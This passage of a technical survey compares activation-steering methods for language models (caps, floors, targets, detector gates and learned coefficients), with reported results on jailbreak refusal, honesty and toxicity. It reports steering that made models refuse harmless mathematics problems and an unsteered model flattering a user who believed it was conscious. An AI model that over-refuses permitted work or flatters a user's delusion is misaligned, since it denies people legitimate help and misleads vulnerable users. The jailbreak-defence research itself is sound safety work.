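Suppose that in the worked example the feature's value varies as much on neutral text as on text with the feature, so that on neutral text it usually falls between 0 and 4. To remove the feature, one can cap the value at 4. A, which had nothing to remove, stays at 1, while B drops from 5 to 4 and C from 9 to 4, so all three are within the neutral range. Subtracting 6 from each would have left them at −5, −1 and 3.

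A cap suits an unwanted feature that is absent on most inputs, such as a tendency to cheat on a test instead of doing the task. A floor suits a feature that a model should always have, such as honesty. Together, they can keep a projection within a range.

The value that triggers an edit can differ from the value the edit sets. Herbster and colleagues used the boundary of their honesty classifier as the trigger. Their Steer-to-Target-Projection method resets only the tokens on the dishonest side, moving them to a target well above the boundary. With a boundary of 5 and a target of 8, a token at 4.9 would jump to 8 while a token at 5.1 stayed at 5.1. A second method, Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, avoids this jump. At its basic setting, it reflects each token below the boundary to the same distance above it, so 4.9 becomes 5.1 and 1 becomes 9.

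One way to choose a limit is to take a percentile of the projections in ordinary text. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor to keep a model writing coherent English. It sets the floor midway between the tails of two distributions, one recorded while the model described a concept and the other while the model acted it out. The floor applies to the cosine between h and the direction, which is p divided by the length of h, so a longer activation needs a larger projection to reach it. The rotations in COAST depend on length in a similar way.

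### Activation capping on the Assistant Axis

The largest test of a one-sided limit comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They wanted to stop chatbots from slipping out of their usual helpful character. To find a direction for that character, they had three models play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They subtracted the mean activation over the roles from the mean activation when the model answered as itself. They call the result the Assistant Axis, and a high projection onto it means the model is behaving like the standard assistant.

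Projections stayed high in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but drifted down when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues measured the projection on the first turn and made a harmful request on the second. Low projections correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). A low projection did not guarantee bad behaviour, since the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant.

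Their remedy is

h ← h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0),

where τ is the limit. They call it activation capping, but with this formula it works as a floor: if the projection is below τ, the edit raises it to τ, and otherwise nothing happens.

The candidate values for τ were the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses, in which the models had answered questions either as themselves or in a role. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. It was also close to the mean projection of the ordinary assistant, so the floor was at a typical value for normal behaviour. If projections are spread evenly around their mean, such a floor changes about half of the activations in ordinary answers. In the worked example, this corresponds to a floor of 8, which gives 8, 8 and 9.

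Lu and colleagues found that they had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers to get a useful effect. They varied the number of layers and their depth, and settled on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They applied the floor at every token.

To measure harm, the researchers used 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each pairing an instruction to adopt a dubious persona with a harmful question. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the question came without the persona. A language model judged the answers, and it had agreed with a human rater on 91.6 per cent of 200 samples. To measure capability, they used 541 problems from IFEval, 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 from GSM8K and 171 from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence included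 because they suspected the edit might weaken softer skills.

The floor cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in relative terms without lowering performance on the four tests, and some settings slightly improved performance. Given the rates above, the model would still give harmful answers to about a quarter to a third of the jailbreak prompts.

They also replayed some long conversations with the floor in place. In one, a user had come to believe that Qwen was waking up, and mentioned that family members were worried. The unsteered model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the floor, Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replays kept the user's original messages, so the simulated user did not react to the new answers.

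These results show that a floor at a typical value can sharply reduce one kind of harm and leave tested abilities intact. They probably overstate the benefits somewhat, because Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests they report. They had earlier found that adding a constant along the axis also reduced harmful answers, but they did not report capability results for a tuned constant alongside those for the floor. The experiment therefore supports using a floor but does not show that it works better than adding a constant.

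### The smallest move to a calibrated boundary

Lu and colleagues chose their limit by its effect on both harm and ability. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) presents MERA, a method that tries to steer a model away from mistakes. MERA's limit is chosen by whether it makes answers more accurate, and the method includes a rule for when not to steer.

It begins with a linear probe, a simple formula w·h that predicts from an activation how wrong the model's answer will be. The error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. MERA then looks for the smallest edit δ that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

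minimise ‖δ‖² subject to w·(h + δ) ≤ τ.

Only the part of δ along w can lower the prediction, so the best edit lies entirely along w and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold:

δ = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w if w·h > τ, and δ = 0 otherwise.

If v is w scaled to length 1, MERA's edit caps projections at τ/‖w‖. If the feature in the worked example were a tendency to make mistakes and the limit were 4, the inputs would end up at 1, 4 and 4.

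To choose τ, Hedström and colleagues tried about ten values on a separate set of labelled questions and kept the one that raised accuracy most. The improvement also had to be large enough that luck was an unlikely explanation. With K candidate thresholds, N questions and an accepted risk of error δ₀, it had to exceed

b = √(log(2K/δ₀) / (2N)).

With ten candidate thresholds and a risk of 1 per cent, a threshold passes only if it raises accuracy by more than 6 percentage points on 1,000 questions, or by more than 12 on 250. MERA leaves individual activations alone if they look fine, and if no threshold passes, it doesn't steer on that task at all.

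MERA was tested on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, with edits at every layer and token. The five tasks were spotting spam, answering yes-or-no questions, judging sentiment, and two sets of MMLU questions. Results were scored by steering performance impact (SPI). If accuracy rises, SPI is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved, so a rise from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5. If accuracy falls, SPI is the share of the original accuracy lost, expressed as a negative number, so a fall from 60 to 30 per cent scores −0.5.

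MERA was tested on 60 combinations of task, model and method of reading the model's answer, with two such methods used. It improved accuracy in 24 combinations, changed nothing in 34, and reduced accuracy very slightly, with an SPI of −0.01, in two. The largest gain was 0.87, on spam. On MMLU, it improved accuracy in only three of 24 attempts. Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak MMLU results partly to the limits of a linear probe, and consider the method's ability to detect such cases and avoid steering one of its strengths.

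The constants in the comparison did worse, but they were weak baselines. One of them, adding a classifier's weights directly, destroyed all of the model's accuracy in six of the 60 combinations. Hedström and colleagues had not tuned that edit's strength, so this compares a calibrated limit with an uncalibrated constant. They also caution that steering against errors on one task might harm other abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds that MERA assumes the data it should protect are the same as the target data, which is often untrue.

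### Limiting strength by the spread of normal activations

MERA uses only the projection onto one direction, but an activation with an ordinary projection can still be unusual in other ways. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength from the activation's position along many directions at once. It pushes as hard as possible while keeping the activation among those that naturally show the feature.

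One way to set the range is to collect activations from prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour, and reduce them to the few dimensions in which they vary most. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new activation is from the centre of this group, in units of the group's own spread. A step in a direction where the group varies little therefore adds more distance than an equal step where it varies a lot. The limit on this distance, ε, is set so that 95 per cent of the group fall within it.

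Let z be the activation's position relative to the centre, and u the steering vector, both in these rescaled units. The strength is the largest α for which ‖z + αu‖ ≤ ε, which comes from solving a quadratic equation:

α = (−z·u + √((z·u)² − ‖u‖²(‖z‖² − ε²))) / ‖u‖².

If the number under the square root is negative, no strength brings the activation inside the limit. The method then uses α = −z·u/‖u‖², which brings the activation as close to the limit as possible.

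If the feature were the only dimension, this rule would be a target. In the worked example the usual range ends at 10, so the largest permitted edits are +9 for A, +5 for B and +1 for C, which bring all three to 10. The rule differs from a target when there is a second dimension. Suppose the second dimension measures formality, and the normal region is a circle with a radius of 2 around the typical cheerful text. An activation with typical formality can go up to 10. One that is 1.6 units more formal than usual can go only to 8 + √(2² − 1.6²) = 9.2, and one whose formality is more than 2 units from typical goes to 8. The rule therefore moves an activation less if it is already unusual in other ways.

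Vogels and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using seven datasets that required a single answer and three that required open-ended text. They compared it with MERA and with contrastive activation addition at constant strengths of 1 and 1.5. The table gives averages over the six models. SPI here measures how often steering corrected an answer that lacked the intended behaviour, and lower perplexity means more predictable text.

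| Method | SPI, single answers | SPI, open-ended text | Perplexity, open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Constant of 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Constant of 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering had the strongest effect in both settings. Its text was slightly less predictable than text steered with either constant strength, so it came third of the four on perplexity when Vogels and colleagues averaged the ranks.

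MERA's poor result on open-ended text comes almost entirely from the refusal dataset, one of the three tested. Its average perplexity there was 14.5, and some answers collapsed into repeated fragments. In-Distribution Steering and a constant strength of 1 both did well on that dataset, with SPIs of 0.86 and 0.84, and the constant had the lower perplexity. On the other two datasets, MERA and In-Distribution Steering were about level in both effect and perplexity.

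Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger average strengths, which build up over layers and tokens until the activations leave the normal region. Their figures for Gemma-2-2B only partly support this. MERA's average strength was 0.27 or 0.28 on all three datasets, yet the text collapsed on only one. In-Distribution Steering used a higher average, 0.33, on another dataset, and the text remained readable. Average strength alone therefore cannot explain the collapse, though the way strength is distributed over layers and tokens might.

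The comparison also put MERA at a disadvantage. Vogels and colleagues replaced its error probe with a difference of means and calibrated its threshold on the spam dataset alone, but MERA depends on choosing a threshold for each task and abstaining when none works. The collapse therefore illustrates a general risk of using limits. A limit that suits one task can be badly wrong for another, and a modest constant may then be safer.

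In-Distribution Steering has a similar weakness. It defines the normal region from the last token of each prompt, then applies the limit to every token, including those in the answer. It also keeps only 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, so it could miss an edit that pushes an activation far outside its usual range in the remaining dimensions. Keeping more did not help in the tests, because distances become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. Steering tended to work better with a slightly looser limit, which suggests that it does not fail abruptly at the edge of the normal region.

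### Whether every token should reach the same value

The most serious objection to a target is that projections vary from token to token in ordinary text. Suppose five tokens in a cheerful sentence have projections of 3, 7, 8, 9 and 13. Their mean is 8, so the sentence needs no steering. A target of 8 would still change four of them and erase the difference between a word like "and" and a word like "delighted", a difference that later layers may depend on. Instructions in a prompt also affect some tokens much more than others, so there is little reason to think a model would naturally hold a feature constant.

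Measurement errors make this worse, because a projection can include contributions from other properties that partly overlap with v. If 2 of B's 5 units come from the topic and 3 from cheerfulness, an edit of +3 raises the projection to 8 but the cheerfulness only to 6. Adding a constant would not have copied this error into the activation.

How much this flattening matters depends on the purpose. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* notes that fixing a behaviour regardless of the prompt may be undesirable if the goal is only to bias the model towards it. The auditors, by contrast, wanted the flattening because it would give every application the same amount of gender.

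One compromise is to move each activation only part of the way to the target, by β(t − p) with β between 0 and 1. With a target of 8 and β = 0.75, inputs A, B and C end at 6.25, 7.25 and 8.25. All three are in the usual range and in their original order, but only a quarter as far apart as before. Gaintseva and colleagues use the same kind of scaling to remove a feature, completely with β = 1 and partially with smaller values.

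People who favour one-sided limits have a better reply, because their edits keep most of the variation between tokens. A floor of 6 changes the five tokens' values to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 13, raising only the lowest. All tokens below the floor get the same value, but those are the ones with too little of the feature. This works only if single tokens carry usable information about the feature. Herbster and colleagues found that they did, since honest and dishonest responses remained separable token by token as well as in averages over whole responses.

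Herbster and colleagues also tested their methods in conversations of five or ten turns, where the model had to stay honest or compassionate despite instructions to the contrary. Fixed addition led to a lot of repetition within answers and across turns. The two methods that edited only tokens below the boundary produced much less repetition and kept the intended trait. They also generally preserved more capability, although Steer-to-Target-Projection lost some when it steered Llama towards honesty. These results fit the reply, but neither method is a pure floor. One moves every edited token to the same value, and the other reverses the order of the tokens it edits, so the lowest projection becomes the highest.

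The reply weakens as the limit approaches the typical value. A floor of 8 turns the five tokens into 8, 8, 8, 9 and 13, and Lu and colleagues put their floor at roughly the same point. Their models still did as well on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, so flattening the lower part of one feature may do less damage than the objection implies. But those tests might not detect duller or more uniform prose, which is the first harm someone worried about identical projections would expect.

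## The case for steering in proportion to a detector

A floor or a cap uses the steered feature itself to determine which inputs to edit. Often the reason for steering lies elsewhere. A company may want its chatbot to refuse requests for help with crime, but the refusal direction is a poor guide to which requests those are. A cleverly disguised request has a low refusal projection, and so does a question about the euro, so a floor on refusal would raise both. People who favour detectors separate the two jobs: one measurement determines whether and how much to steer, and the steering vector determines only the direction. The rule is

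h′ = h + αgv,

where g is the detector's gate, between 0 and 1, and α is the strength when the gate is fully open. Zhu and Zhu point out that several adjustable rules are still additions along a direction, with a coefficient that depends on the activation.

Steering in proportion to a detector is attractive because most inputs need no edit. If the gate is 0 for a recipe or a piece of code, steering cannot harm it, however large α is.

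### An on/off condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built the simplest version, conditional activation steering (CAST), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST uses a condition vector c to recognise a kind of prompt and a behaviour vector v to change the response. To get c for harmful requests, they had a model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, then paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over each prompt and took the direction in which the pooled averages varied most. To get v, they applied the same procedure to replies that opened with a refusal or with agreement.

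While the model runs, CAST compares an activation with its own projection onto c. The cosine similarity of the two simplifies to

s = |c·h| / (‖c‖‖h‖),

although Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function in practice. The gate is 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. In some layers harmful prompts have the lower similarity, so the comparison has to run the other way. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, steering switched on when s at layer 7 fell below 0.048. A search over layers, thresholds and both comparisons picks the combination with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed detections and false alarms.

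*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which used CAST as a baseline, notes that CAST's check happens only while the model reads the prompt. After that, steering is either on or off. *PatchBench* (2026) gave CAST the same refusal vector and strength as unconditional steering. CAST therefore turns steering on or off at a fixed strength, and α still needs tuning.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts they had not used to build the vectors. In the three models for which they list figures, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19–53 per cent to 83–91 per cent, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt raised both rates indiscriminately.

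Conditions can also be combined, as in "refuse if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one subject, such as health. This worked better when the permitted subject was unlike the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions.

### Grading the edit with a probe

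A switch gives a borderline input either everything or nothing. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, designed to make models more truthful, grades the edit instead. It works on the outputs of single attention heads. For each chosen head, a logistic probe gives a score q between 0 and 1 for how truthful the head's output a looks, and the edit is

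a′ = a + α(1 − q + β)v,

where α and β are tuned constants. If β is 0, an output that scores 0.2 gets a push of 0.8α and one that scores 0.9 gets 0.1α. A positive β adds a minimum push that even a perfect score does not remove.

The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues used 40 questions in one setting and 408 in another. They also sorted the questions into clusters and gave each cluster its own probes and steering vectors, on the theory that a model makes different kinds of false statement for different reasons. An experiment on LLaMA-7B separated the effects of the two ideas. Its scores combine truthfulness with informativeness, and the unsteered model scored 23.1.

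| Strength | One vector per head | Several vectors per head |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 27.6 | 40.4 |
| Adjusted by the probe | 29.7 | 42.3 |

Adjusting the strength added about 2 points in both cases, while using several vectors added about 13, so most of ACT's benefit came from better directions. The automatic judge may also have overstated the full method's benefit. It rated 24 per cent of answers truthful before steering and 58 per cent after, whereas human raters put the figures at 23 and 48 per cent.

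*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) computes a gate for every token at every steered layer, and can attach it to any steering method. If T(h) is the activation that the method would produce, DSAS uses

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h), with g = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

When T adds λv, this simplifies to h + gλv. The weights w and b come from a logistic regression on 32 toxic sentences and 32 non-toxic control sentences. Individual tokens had no toxicity labels, so the regression uses the average activation of each sentence, reduced to five dimensions to limit overfitting. The gate is then applied to single tokens.

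That mismatch is one reason DSAS worked best with λ above 1. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens that the gate scored as clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic were on average 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages, so an edit sized for whole sentences is too small for those tokens.

In the main experiment, the researchers measured toxicity in the models' continuations of provocative prompts, and utility by perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU. They varied λ from 0 to 10 with and without the gate, so the constant-strength version got the same tuning as the gated version. At a given level of toxicity, the gated version generally kept more utility. The table gives the toxicity percentage at the best setting that raised perplexity by no more than 5 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3 per cent.

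| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Constant addition with the DSAS gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

This is a fairer test of a constant than most, but both utility measures use text that needed no steering. Wikipedia is rarely toxic, so a working gate stays nearly closed there and perplexity barely changes. Neither measure shows how well the model writes when the gate is open. A smaller demonstration, in which the researchers steered a model away from bananas, suggests that this omission matters. Constant addition turned the opening of a fairy tale into a discussion of programming, and the gate prevented this. But when the prompt was about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model stopped mentioning bananas and produced broken text about numbered files.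 The gate protected the unrelated prompt but did not make steering less disruptive where it applied. In a later test, DSAS did no better than a fixed strength.

### Scaling with presence or with shortfall

ACT steers most strongly when its probe detects little of the wanted feature, while DSAS does so when its probe detects a lot of an unwanted one. Both rules are sensible, but swapping them would be a mistake. Suppose a detector for the steered feature assigns gates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to A, B and C, and the largest permitted edit is 6.

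| Input | Projection before | Gate g | Suppress by 6g | Induce by 6g | Induce by 6(1 − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 9.6 |

Suppression works well. All three inputs end between 0 and 4, the range assumed for neutral text, and A hardly changes. Induction with the same gate fails because A, which needed the largest edit, gets only 0.6, and C, which needed none, gets 5.4. Multiplying by 1 − g instead scales the edit with the shortfall and brings all three inputs into the range of 6 to 10.

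A target's edit is t − p, so it always scales with the shortfall. It is therefore roughly similar to the gate's edit in suppression but very different in induction. For example, a target of 8 raises A by 7 and lowers C by 1. Even in suppression, the two edits can differ in direction. A target of 2 would raise A by 1, because A starts below neutral, whereas a suppressing gate can only lower it.

The problem disappears if the detector looks for something other than the steered feature. A gate that adds politeness in proportion to the insults it detects is probably scaling roughly with how much politeness is missing. The problem arises when someone builds a detector to remove a feature, then reuses it with the sign of the edit reversed to add that feature.

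*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) comes close to steering an image generator in proportion to a detector. Its steering strength is the product of a base value, the similarity between the prompt and the concept, and a factor that rises with a classifier's confidence that the concept is present. The similarity and the confidence factor both have upper limits. The limit on similarity is meant to prevent steering from degrading the picture when the prompt closely matches the concept. The method works for removing concepts. On a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, it reduced detections of nudity from 612 to 105. The formula for adding a concept differs only in its sign. Taken literally, it adds nothing when the prompt is unrelated to the concept, which is where an addition would be most useful.

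### Multiplying the activation

In the table, each gate happens to be a tenth of the projection, so suppressing by 6g multiplies every projection by 0.4 and inducing by 6g multiplies it by 1.6. Multiplying the projection is one way to scale steering with presence, using the activation itself as the detector.

*Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors* (Wang, Yang and Peng, 2025) describes SADI, a method with input-dependent strength. It compares a model's activations on correct and incorrect answers to about 150 questions and selects the K entries with the largest average differences. For a new input, SADI multiplies those entries by 1 + δ and leaves the rest unchanged. The argument for multiplying is that a fixed vector can point away from the meaning of a particular input, while scaling the input's own activations makes the change depend on that input.

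On seven multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2 7B Chat, average accuracy was 64.9 per cent without steering, 68.4 with contrastive activation addition and 70.1 with SADI on attention heads. When SADI instead edited the main activations between layers, accuracy rose on most tasks but fell from 65.1 to 56.0 per cent on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. This version also lowered the combined score for truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA from 66.5 to 25.4, while the version for attention heads raised it to 76.6.

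AUSteer, the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, multiplies at most 100 entries. To choose them, it counts how often an entry is higher for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. If xᵢ is the entry and rᵢ is the share of pairs in which it differs in its more common direction, the edit is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + αrᵢxᵢ or xᵢ′ = xᵢ − αrᵢxᵢ,

with a plus sign if correct answers usually have the higher value. The factor rᵢ is the same for every input, so only the multiplication by xᵢ adapts to the input.

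The reason to edit so few entries is that entries in the same attention head can have opposite effects. On a set of yes-or-no questions, multiplying a single entry of one head raised accuracy from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent, while SADI reached 73.7 per cent by editing all 128 entries of that head. Multiplying other entries in the head lowered accuracy.

Across five reasoning and mathematics tasks, the better version of AUSteer beat SADI by about 2 points on each of three models. On Gemma 2 9B, AUSteer raised average accuracy from 78.2 to 84.0 per cent. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed vector on the same entries gave 82.1 per cent, about two thirds of the gain, and giving every entry the same multiplier gave 83.0.

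Multiplication cannot introduce a feature that is absent, a limit that these accuracy scores do not measure. Raising A from 1 to 8 would require multiplying by 8, which would also raise C from 9 to 72. Multiplication also makes negative values more negative, so it moves an input the wrong way if a helpful entry is negative for that input. SADI and AUSteer probably avoid the worst of these problems because their tasks mainly require a model to make better use of signals it already has.

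### Alignment and familiarity

COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, sets its steering strength using one factor for shortfall and another for whether the input resembles any of the training examples. It changes only the direction of an activation and restores its length afterwards, so the activation moves over the surface of a sphere. The researchers justify preserving the length with measurements from four models, in which the lengths at a given layer typically varied by only 2.5 to 7.3 per cent.

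The route comes from a Schrödinger bridge, a mathematical description of the most likely way for a randomly moving cloud of points to get from one distribution to another. Here the first cloud consists of activations from undesired answers and the second of activations from desired ones. Fitting the bridge gives each example a weight. COBRAS then moves a new activation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, in several small steps, recalculating the direction each time. The total distance is

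T · s · g · θ₀,

where T is the overall strength and θ₀ is the angle between the activation and the average desired direction μ. The alignment coefficient s is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ cos θ₀)),

where κ controls how sharply it falls. If κ is 2, an activation at 120 degrees to μ has an s of 0.88 and one at 60 degrees has an s of 0.12. The distance also includes the angle itself, so the first activation moves about 15 times as far as the second.

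The support gate g handles unfamiliar prompts. A mathematics problem may happen to point away from μ and so get a large s, though nothing in a set of questions about misconceptions shows how to steer it. COBRAS scores how close the end of the prompt is to the examples, and compares the result with scores for ordinary prompts from the same task. Let r be the share of those prompts with better support than the new one. Then

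g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − k)),

where k is a chosen cut-off. With k at 0.9, a prompt with an r of 0.95 gets half the usual edit, and a prompt less familiar than every reference prompt gets none. COBRAS calculates g once per prompt and s for every token.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the TruthfulQA score for truth and informativeness rose from 43.0 to 68.1, compared with 61.0 for contrastive activation addition. However, the share of informative answers fell from 97.6 to 84.9 per cent. When the researchers applied the same steering to MMLU and to school mathematics, accuracy stayed close to the unsteered level, while several other methods lowered it a lot.

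The familiarity check seems to account for much of that protection. In another test on the same model, the researchers added a simpler gate, based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples, to four methods including contrastive activation addition. All four then kept nearly normal accuracy on MMLU and mathematics, though the gate lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Someone worried only about unrelated inputs could therefore keep a constant steering strength and add a gate, without using the rest of COBRAS, which slowed generation by 32 per cent at its standard settings.

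### Missed detections and false alarms

Both kinds of detector error occurred when Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested CAST on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They disguised 100 harmful questions with seven jailbreak techniques. With one of these, Qwen2.5-7B refused 25 per cent of the questions without steering and 25 per cent with CAST, which suggests that the condition almost never triggered. Over all seven techniques, CAST brought refusals to 67 per cent, while adding a refusal vector to every prompt brought them to 100. (CAST builds its refusal vector differently, so the gate may not explain the entire gap.)

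The false alarms had a larger effect. With CAST, all three models scored zero on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Llama 3.1 8B had scored 81 and 45 per cent on them before. When Sheng and colleagues plotted the condition values for that model, most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. A standard check for excessive refusal would not have revealed the problem, because the same model still answered 90 per cent of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.

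A threshold depends on the examples used to set it. CAST's search finds a value that separates two particular collections of prompts, so other kinds of harmless text can fall on either side of it. The mathematics result doesn't mean that CAST always behaves this way. In the DSAS experiments, which used CAST to detect toxicity, Qwen 2.5 7B kept its full MMLU accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST also preserved utility almost perfectly, but toxicity fell only from 18.5 to 14.1 per cent, which could mean that CAST seldom applied steering.

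When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken refusals than correct ones. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen 1.5, CAST refused 90.7 per cent of harmful prompts and 2.2 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests would produce about 91 correct refusals and 2,200 mistaken ones. An F1 score calculated on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts does not reflect this. Unconditional steering would still be worse, because it pushes the model to refuse every harmless request.

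AlphaSteer tries to avoid a threshold. It learns a matrix Δ and uses

h′ = h + λΔh,

choosing Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. To do this, it finds the directions in which harmless activations hardly vary and allows Δ to respond only to those. With 14,000 harmless prompts, the three models refused 92 to 98 per cent of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of their ability on four utility tests.

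The matrix now does the detecting, so it depends on data as a detector would. With 3,000 harmless prompts instead of 14,000, the average utility score on Llama fell from 67.3 to 52.9. Removing only the mathematics from the full set did little harm. Llama's GSM8K score stayed at 84 per cent, and Qwen's fell from 95 to 91. A broad sample of harmless text seems to matter more than an example of every subject, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot predict what users will ask.

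### Whether a detector measures the amount

Even a detector that makes no errors may not indicate how far to move an activation. A logistic gate outputs a probability, and the DSAS paper reports that its gate was well calibrated, meaning roughly that 70 per cent of the cases rated 0.7 were toxic. But a case rated 0.7 is not necessarily 70 per cent as toxic as one rated 1. If the classifier is unsure whether a sentence is an insult or a quotation, half an edit is too weak if it is an insult and unnecessary if it is a quotation.

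Confident probabilities also bunch together near 0 or 1. With a gate of 1 / (1 + e^(−2(p − 5))), a projection of 7 gives 0.98 and a projection of 9 gives nearly 1. Both inputs get almost the same push although one has much more of the feature, so the method behaves like CAST's switch. A useless probe gives about 0.5 for every input, which amounts to fixed steering at half strength. The DSAS researchers regard this as a safe way to fail.

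The best direction for detecting a feature may be the wrong one for changing it. A classifier can use anything that correlates with the feature, including things that have no effect on the output. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of direction on LLaMA-7B. Fixed steering along the probe's weights scored 27.6 for truth and informativeness, while steering the same kind of heads along the difference of means scored 29.9. The gap is small, but it is a reason not to assume that a good probe is also a good steering vector.

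When the condition and the feature are different things, the gate has no information about the amount at all. Two harmful requests may both open CAST's gate fully while their refusal projections are 1 and 9. A push of 6 suits the first and overshoots for the second, just as a constant would. One remedy is to let the detector determine whether to steer and let a target determine how far:

h′ = h + g(t − p)v.

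If the target is 8, both requests end at 8 when g is 1, and a harmless question stays where it was when g is 0. COBRAS is the closest to this of the methods here, because it multiplies a measure of familiarity by a measure of how far the activation still is from its target.

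## The case for learning the amount or correcting it by feedback

Targets, limits and gates compute the amount of steering from a measurement made before the edit, usually a projection or a probability. Neither measurement shows how strongly the model will respond. When steering toward cheerfulness, two activations may both have a projection of 5 but need very different amounts. In one case the model may already be about to write something cheerful, while in the other an instruction to sound stern may lead later layers to undo part of the edit. In Herbster and colleagues' honesty experiments, even targets far above the mean for honest text produced less honest answers than a plain instruction did.

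One remedy is to learn the amount of steering from examples of good output. Another is to apply some steering, measure its effect, and correct the amount while the model is running.

### Learning the coefficient from ten examples

Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), the method that Hsu and colleagues propose, keeps a fixed direction v at each layer and learns only the coefficient. The edit is

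h′ = h + (c·[h, 1])v,

where [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. The vector c, called the sensing vector, is therefore one number longer than h. If c is written as [w, b], the coefficient is w·h + b, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant.

Simple choices of c reproduce rules from earlier sections:

- c = [0, α] gives a coefficient of 0·h + α = α, which is fixed strength.
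- c = [−v, t] gives −v·h + t = t − p, which moves every projection to the target t.

CLAS can learn either rule or a different one, because w can point in any direction. For example, the coefficient could depend on whether the model is copying a quotation. But the coefficient is a linear function of h, so it cannot stay at zero over a range of inputs and then rise. CLAS therefore cannot exactly reproduce a cap, a floor or an on/off gate.

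Training starts with every sensing vector at zero, so the model initially behaves normally. The training data are ten prompts that do not mention the behaviour, paired with good completions. For example, one task pairs programming problems that do not specify a language with solutions in C++. Gradient descent adjusts the sensing vectors at all layers together to make the completions more probable, without changing the model's weights. The directions come from a separate set of examples that is easier to collect, usually 200 prompts labelled for whether they contain the concept.

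Tuning is fast because the model does not have to generate any text. It took one to four minutes per task on average, depending on the model. Searching for a constant strength took between 35 minutes and almost three hours, because the model had to generate answers at every strength for a judge to score.

A learned coefficient can also change sign partway through an answer. Hsu and colleagues asked models to fill three fields in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read: first a negative version of a document, then a positive version, then an exact copy. With a single sentiment direction at each layer, CLAS got both versions right and kept the copy almost perfect. None of 40 constants did well on both versions, as expected, since a constant has only one sign. Constants strong enough to change the tone of ordinary text also often broke the JSON format.

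### How CLAS compared with a constant

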